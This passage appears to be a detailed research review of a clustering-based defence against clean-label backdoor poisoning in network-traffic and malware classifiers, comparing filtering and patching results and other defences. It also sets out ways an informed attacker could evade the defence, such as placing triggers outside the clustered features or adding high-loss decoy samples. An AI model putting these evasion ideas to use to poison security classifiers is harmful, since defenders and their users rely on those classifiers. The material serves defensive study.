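The number of training runs depends on the window size, not the number of clusters. With 5% windows and a stop at 80%, the defender trains about 16 models for scoring and then the final one. The early models train on less data than the final one, so the process should take less than 17 times as long as ordinary training. The conference paper calls this overhead reasonable for decision trees and small neural networks, though it reports no running times. The overhead could be prohibitive for a large neural network.

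The clustering may be the greater obstacle at the scale of a security company. The running time of scikit-learn's version of OPTICS grows with the square of the number of samples, according to its source code, *_optics.py*. The Neris training set, with roughly 143,000 samples, contains about ten billion pairs. Ten million benign files, a plausible number for a commercial malware classifier, would take nearly 5,000 times as much work. Other versions of OPTICS use a spatial index to avoid most of the comparisons, which should work well with only 4 features and perhaps less well with 16. The group used a 10% sample of EMBER to speed up its many experiments, so it had only about 30,000 benign files to cluster.

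## Judging the result: network traffic, malware and attackers who adapt

How much the extra training helps depends heavily on the type of model. With gradient boosting on network traffic, the method removed almost all of the backdoor's effect and left a usable classifier. The neural network did much worse on the same traffic. The evidence on malware files is limited. Unless stated otherwise, the traffic results below come from the conference version of *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. The results for malware and the loss-change test come from the preprint.

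### Gradient boosting on network traffic

Oprea's group poisoned the Neris training data at five rates from 0.1% to 5%. At each rate, it ran two versions of the attack, one that picks trigger features with a decision tree and one that uses SHAP, and repeated both with five random seeds. The table shows the averages for the full trigger, with the defender stopping at 80% of the clusters.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, filtering | Attack success, patching | F1, filtering | F1, patching |
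|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Filtering almost eliminated the attack at every rate except 0.5%. The 6.5% average there could mean that a little malicious traffic got through in every run, or that the attack succeeded about 65% of the time in one run and failed in the other nine. The difference would matter to a company that cleans one dataset and trains one model, but the group reports no spread for these figures. The averages also combine the two versions of the attack, so they can't show whether the SHAP version, which ranks features differently from the defence, did better.

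Patching left attack success at about 10% at every poisoning rate above 0.1%. Part of the trigger probably survived in features of the patched samples that the patch did not cover. Poisoned samples that the defender mistakenly accepted as clean can't explain most of the remaining success. At poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, fewer than 1% of the poisoned samples entered the presumed-clean set, and filtering with the same threshold left almost no backdoor.

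The group recommends patching to defenders who want to preserve the model's usefulness. Averaged over the five poisoning rates, patching's F1 score is only about one point higher than filtering's, and filtering did better at three of the five. But patching avoided filtering's two bad results, at 0.1% and 2% poisoning, where filtering led to a false positive rate of about 0.2%, compared with 0.02% to 0.04% at the other rates. On 100,000 benign samples, that is about 200 false alarms instead of 20 to 40. Filtering had presumably removed kinds of harmless traffic that also occurred in the test data, so the model no longer recognised them.

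The tables have no F1 score for the same model trained on unpoisoned data, so it is hard to say how much the cleaning reduced the model's usefulness. The nearest substitute is the 95.9% from the 2023 attack paper, but some of the defended models score higher, so the two sets of experiments may not match exactly. The group also doesn't report what share of the training data is lost to filtering. If the largest of 700 clusters held half of the benign samples and the rest were equal in size, removing 140 clusters would discard about a tenth of the benign data. The true share could be much smaller or larger if the cluster sizes vary widely.

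The loss-change test in the preprint kept the F1 score near 97%. With filtering, however, attacks still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, compared with 80% to 88% without a defense. The test can miss poisons spread over several clusters, which may explain why many attacks still succeeded.

### The neural network and the generated trigger

After filtering at the 80% threshold, the neural network was too inaccurate on traffic for a security team to use. Its F1 score was only 46% to 65%, compared with 92.7% for a clean network in the attack paper. Its false positive rate was 0.8% to 1.6%, or roughly 800 to 1,600 false alarms per 100,000 benign samples.

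The cleaning also caught fewer poisons than it did with gradient boosting, leaving between 11% and 32% of them in the presumed-clean set. At 0.5% poisoning, about 226 of the 714 poisons remained. About 143 poisons were enough for the attack on gradient boosting to succeed 51% of the time. The conference paper does not report an attack success rate for the defended network. In the group's test of Selective Amnesia, the attack on an undefended network succeeded 65% of the time.

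The group calls the 80% threshold a good baseline for both types of model, but these figures don't support that for the neural network. The group doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps a small network trained on one benign cluster and all the malicious samples classifies unfamiliar benign traffic erratically. The ranking by loss would then be unreliable, and the defender would both keep poisoned samples and reject traffic the model needs.

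The filter also missed many poisons that used the stealthy generated trigger, even with gradient boosting. F1 scores stayed between 89% and 93%, but 31% to 65% of the poisons remained. At 5% poisoning, about 4,700 of 7,152 poisons were still in the training data. The group argues that this matters less than it seems, because the generated trigger gives up some effectiveness for stealth and has limited success even when poisons remain. The conference paper reports no attack success rates to support this argument.

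The generated trigger can also disguise malicious traffic from neural networks whose training data was never poisoned, a result already reported in the attack paper. Cleaning the training data cannot prevent this, and the group treats it as outside the method's scope.

### Malware files

For the malware experiments in the preprint, the group trained LightGBM on a tenth of EMBER and ran each setting only twice. Filtering at the 80% threshold left attack success between 6% and 21%, while the undefended attack reached 59.4% at 2% poisoning. Filtering helped, but it worked less well than on network traffic.

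Patching sometimes left the model easier to attack than no defense at all. At 2% poisoning, it raised attack success from 59.4% to 68.2%. With the loss-change test, it raised the combined attack's success from 3.9% to 19.9% at 0.5% poisoning. One possible reason is that patching scrambles the most important features of the suspicious files. Any part of the trigger outside the patch may then become the most consistent pattern left in those files, and so the easiest for the model to learn.

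Each setting was run only twice, so chance could also explain some of this. Utomo and colleagues repeated each of the group's three attack strategies three times on EMBER, adding the trigger to randomly chosen benign files. Attack success had a standard deviation of 6 to 15 percentage points. The 9-point rise from 59.4% to 68.2% is well within that range, but the rise from 3.9% to 19.9% is harder to attribute to chance.

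Filtering with the loss-change test gave the best malware result, reducing the combined attack's success rate to between 1.4% and 1.8%. But the undefended attack succeeded only 3.9% of the time at 0.5% poisoning, so the defence had little to prevent. The combined attack was much stronger in experiments by Utomo and colleagues, where it succeeded 47% of the time at 1% poisoning on a larger sample of EMBER. When they planted the trigger in benign files that resemble malware, success rose to 87%. The group's defence has not been tested against the combined attack at that strength.

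As with traffic, the preprint's tables don't include an F1 score for a clean model trained on the same data or the share of files discarded. In 2021, Severi and colleagues measured an F1 score of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 1.12% for a clean LightGBM model. That model had ten times as much training data, so some of the difference between it and a defended model would be due to the defended model's smaller sample.

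### When to filter and when to patch

On the available evidence, filtering at 80% is the best choice for gradient boosting on traffic. Patching makes sense if false alarms are very harmful and the defender can accept missing about one in ten malicious samples with the trigger. The loss-change test has a higher F1 score, but it leaves too much of the backdoor intact to be a good choice.

On malware, the defender should filter rather than patch, at least until someone repeats the experiments with more runs. The choice of stopping rule is less clear. The loss-change test did well against the combined attack, but that attack was weak, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The test also failed on traffic, which is a reason to prefer the fixed threshold on malware too.

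None of these settings gives a usable neural network on traffic. A company that can choose its model could switch to gradient boosting.

Defenders may be tempted to choose the weaker options because they notice false alarms soon after deploying a model but cannot measure attack success without knowing the trigger. If they adjust the method until the false alarms stop, they will tend to end up with patching or the loss-change test, which left more of the backdoor in place on network traffic.

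### Attackers who know the defence

In all these experiments, the attacker ignored the defence. In the conference paper, the group discusses four ways an informed attacker could adapt but tests none of them.

First, the attacker could build the trigger from features outside the few that the defender uses for clustering. The poisoned samples would have nothing unusual in common in the features used for clustering. Each would join a cluster of harmless samples that matched the rest of its traffic, and the cluster's average loss would hardly change. The group replies that an attacker would have difficulty finding enough features that they can control and the defender ignores. A trigger made of less important features would probably also work less well.

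The second part of this reply is plausible, but an attacker might compensate by adding more poisoned samples. When Severi and colleagues limited the malware trigger to the 17 controllable features, the attack on LightGBM weakened, and doubling the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% roughly restored its strength. This evidence is indirect, because the team chose those features for being easy to change, and some of them may be important.

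Spelter and colleagues tested seven traffic features as triggers, one at a time, against a neural network. Timing features worked at very low poisoning rates, while features such as packets per second needed many more poisons. The results support the group's view that the choice of feature matters, but they also suggest that a classifier can have more features suitable for a trigger than the four the group kept for traffic. The experiment used a different dataset, and clean-label attacks may need more poisons.

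An attacker could also place some of the poisons in the largest cluster, which the defender accepts without checking. The group argues that it would be hard to estimate where the training data is dense and to put poisons there without weakening the attack. It adds that no existing stealthy attack actively targets dense regions.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the group's own combined attack. As Severi and colleagues described it in 2021, the attack first selects the feature that points most strongly towards "benign". It then picks a value of that feature that is both common and typical of benign files, which the paper calls the "highest density" value. It sets aside all files without that value and repeats the process on the rest.

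The claim may still hold in a narrower sense. The combined attack looks for values that are common in the trigger's own features, while the defender clusters on a separately chosen set of features, so a trigger that many files share does not necessarily fall in the largest cluster. But an attack that aims for dense regions has existed since 2021, and it is still an open question how often its poisons end up in the cluster the defender trusts.

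The attacker could also spread the poisons over many clusters by using several triggers, each in a different set of poisons. Oprea's group expects this to weaken the backdoor because the model would see each trigger less often. Spreading the poisons also would not make them look harmless, since each cluster would still contain unfamiliar values.

Finally, the attacker could add odd but harmless samples with a high loss, which would fill the last 20% of the ranking so that the defender accepts the poisoned clusters ahead of them. The group considers this easier than the other strategies but says it would require changing so much of the training data that the attack would no longer be stealthy. Without an experiment, it is uncertain how much data the attacker would have to change. The threshold counts clusters, not samples, so relatively few added samples may be enough if they form many tiny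 clusters.

### Stronger attacks and outside tests

The group cites, but does not test, a stealthier attack on malware classifiers called *Jigsaw Puzzle*. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. The attack's trigger is therefore designed to work only when combined with features typical of the attacker's own malware family. The classifier should still recognise other malware with the same trigger as malicious, which leaves fewer signs of the backdoor in the model.

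The researchers tested the attack on Android apps with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Across ten malware families, 74% to 98% of the protected malware passed as benign when it carried the trigger. Between 9% and 66% of other malware with the trigger also passed, so the attack was far from perfect at limiting its effect to the protected malware. Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse were ineffective against it. Meta Neural Trojan Detection scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor on the same data, but at most 0.557 against this one, which is barely better than guessing.

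Jigsaw Puzzle would be a demanding test for the 2025 method. Its triggers were 17 to 47 features out of 10,000, which an optimisation procedure selected for their effect on one family, so perhaps few of them are among the features that matter most to the classifier overall. The low number of poisons is less of a concern, since the method handled about 143 on network traffic.

No outside group appears to have tested the 2025 method. Utomo and colleagues cite it but measure how well Isolation Forest, HDBSCAN and Spectral Signatures detect poisons. The HDBSCAN results are the most relevant because HDBSCAN, like the 2025 method, looks for dense clusters. When they planted triggers in benign files resembling malware, HDBSCAN caught 64% to 77% of the poisons from the two conspicuous strategies. It caught 27% to 44% of those from two new strategies, whose attacks still succeeded 79% to 99% of the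 time. One of the new strategies picks values that occur together in benign files, and the other uses a high but not extreme value for each feature.

The group's loss-based scoring might catch some of the poisons that clustering alone misses. A model trained on all the malware and only one benign cluster should have a high loss on benign files that resemble malware. But it would also have a high loss on unpoisoned files of this kind, and the classifier needs them to avoid false alarms.

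A defence can also fail badly if it makes the wrong assumption about the loss of poisoned samples. *RAMP* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack on detectors that read a file's raw bytes. The 2025 method cannot handle these detectors because it needs a table of features. One of the defences *RAMP* tests, Anti-Backdoor Learning, assumes that models learn poisoned samples unusually quickly, so it treats samples with a low loss as suspicious. It left attack success at 99.85% and reduced accuracy on clean files from 98.86% to 55.95%. Oprea's group instead looks for a high loss in a model that has not yet trained on the samples in question, so this result doesn't count directly against its method.

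### Combining the method with other defences

Oprea's group suggests layering the method with defences that work during or after training, and leaves the design of the combination to future work.

A defender with a gradient boosting model cannot use repairs based on fine-tuning, but could check the finished model for a backdoor. This would help because the defender cannot tell from the cleaning alone whether any poisons remain. Meta Neural Trojan Detection is one option, since it detected the group's malware attack in gradient boosting models. However, Yang and colleagues used a 4% poisoning rate in that test, so the check might miss the fainter backdoor that remains after cleaning.

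For a neural network, lighter filtering followed by a repair such as PBP may work better than filtering at 80%, although nobody has tested this combination. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, PBP almost eliminated Jigsaw Puzzle, an Android attack that the filter has never been tested against. Adding the repair could therefore protect against that attack, provided that the defender has some clean data.

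A small trusted dataset could also help with triggers that use features outside the most important ones. Spelter and colleagues train a reference model on such a dataset, then change one feature at a time and compare how the outputs of the reference model and the suspect model change. The features with the largest differences are the most likely to be part of a trigger. In three examples, the poisoned feature ranked first twice and second once. A defender could add the highest-ranked features to those used for clustering and run the cleaning again.
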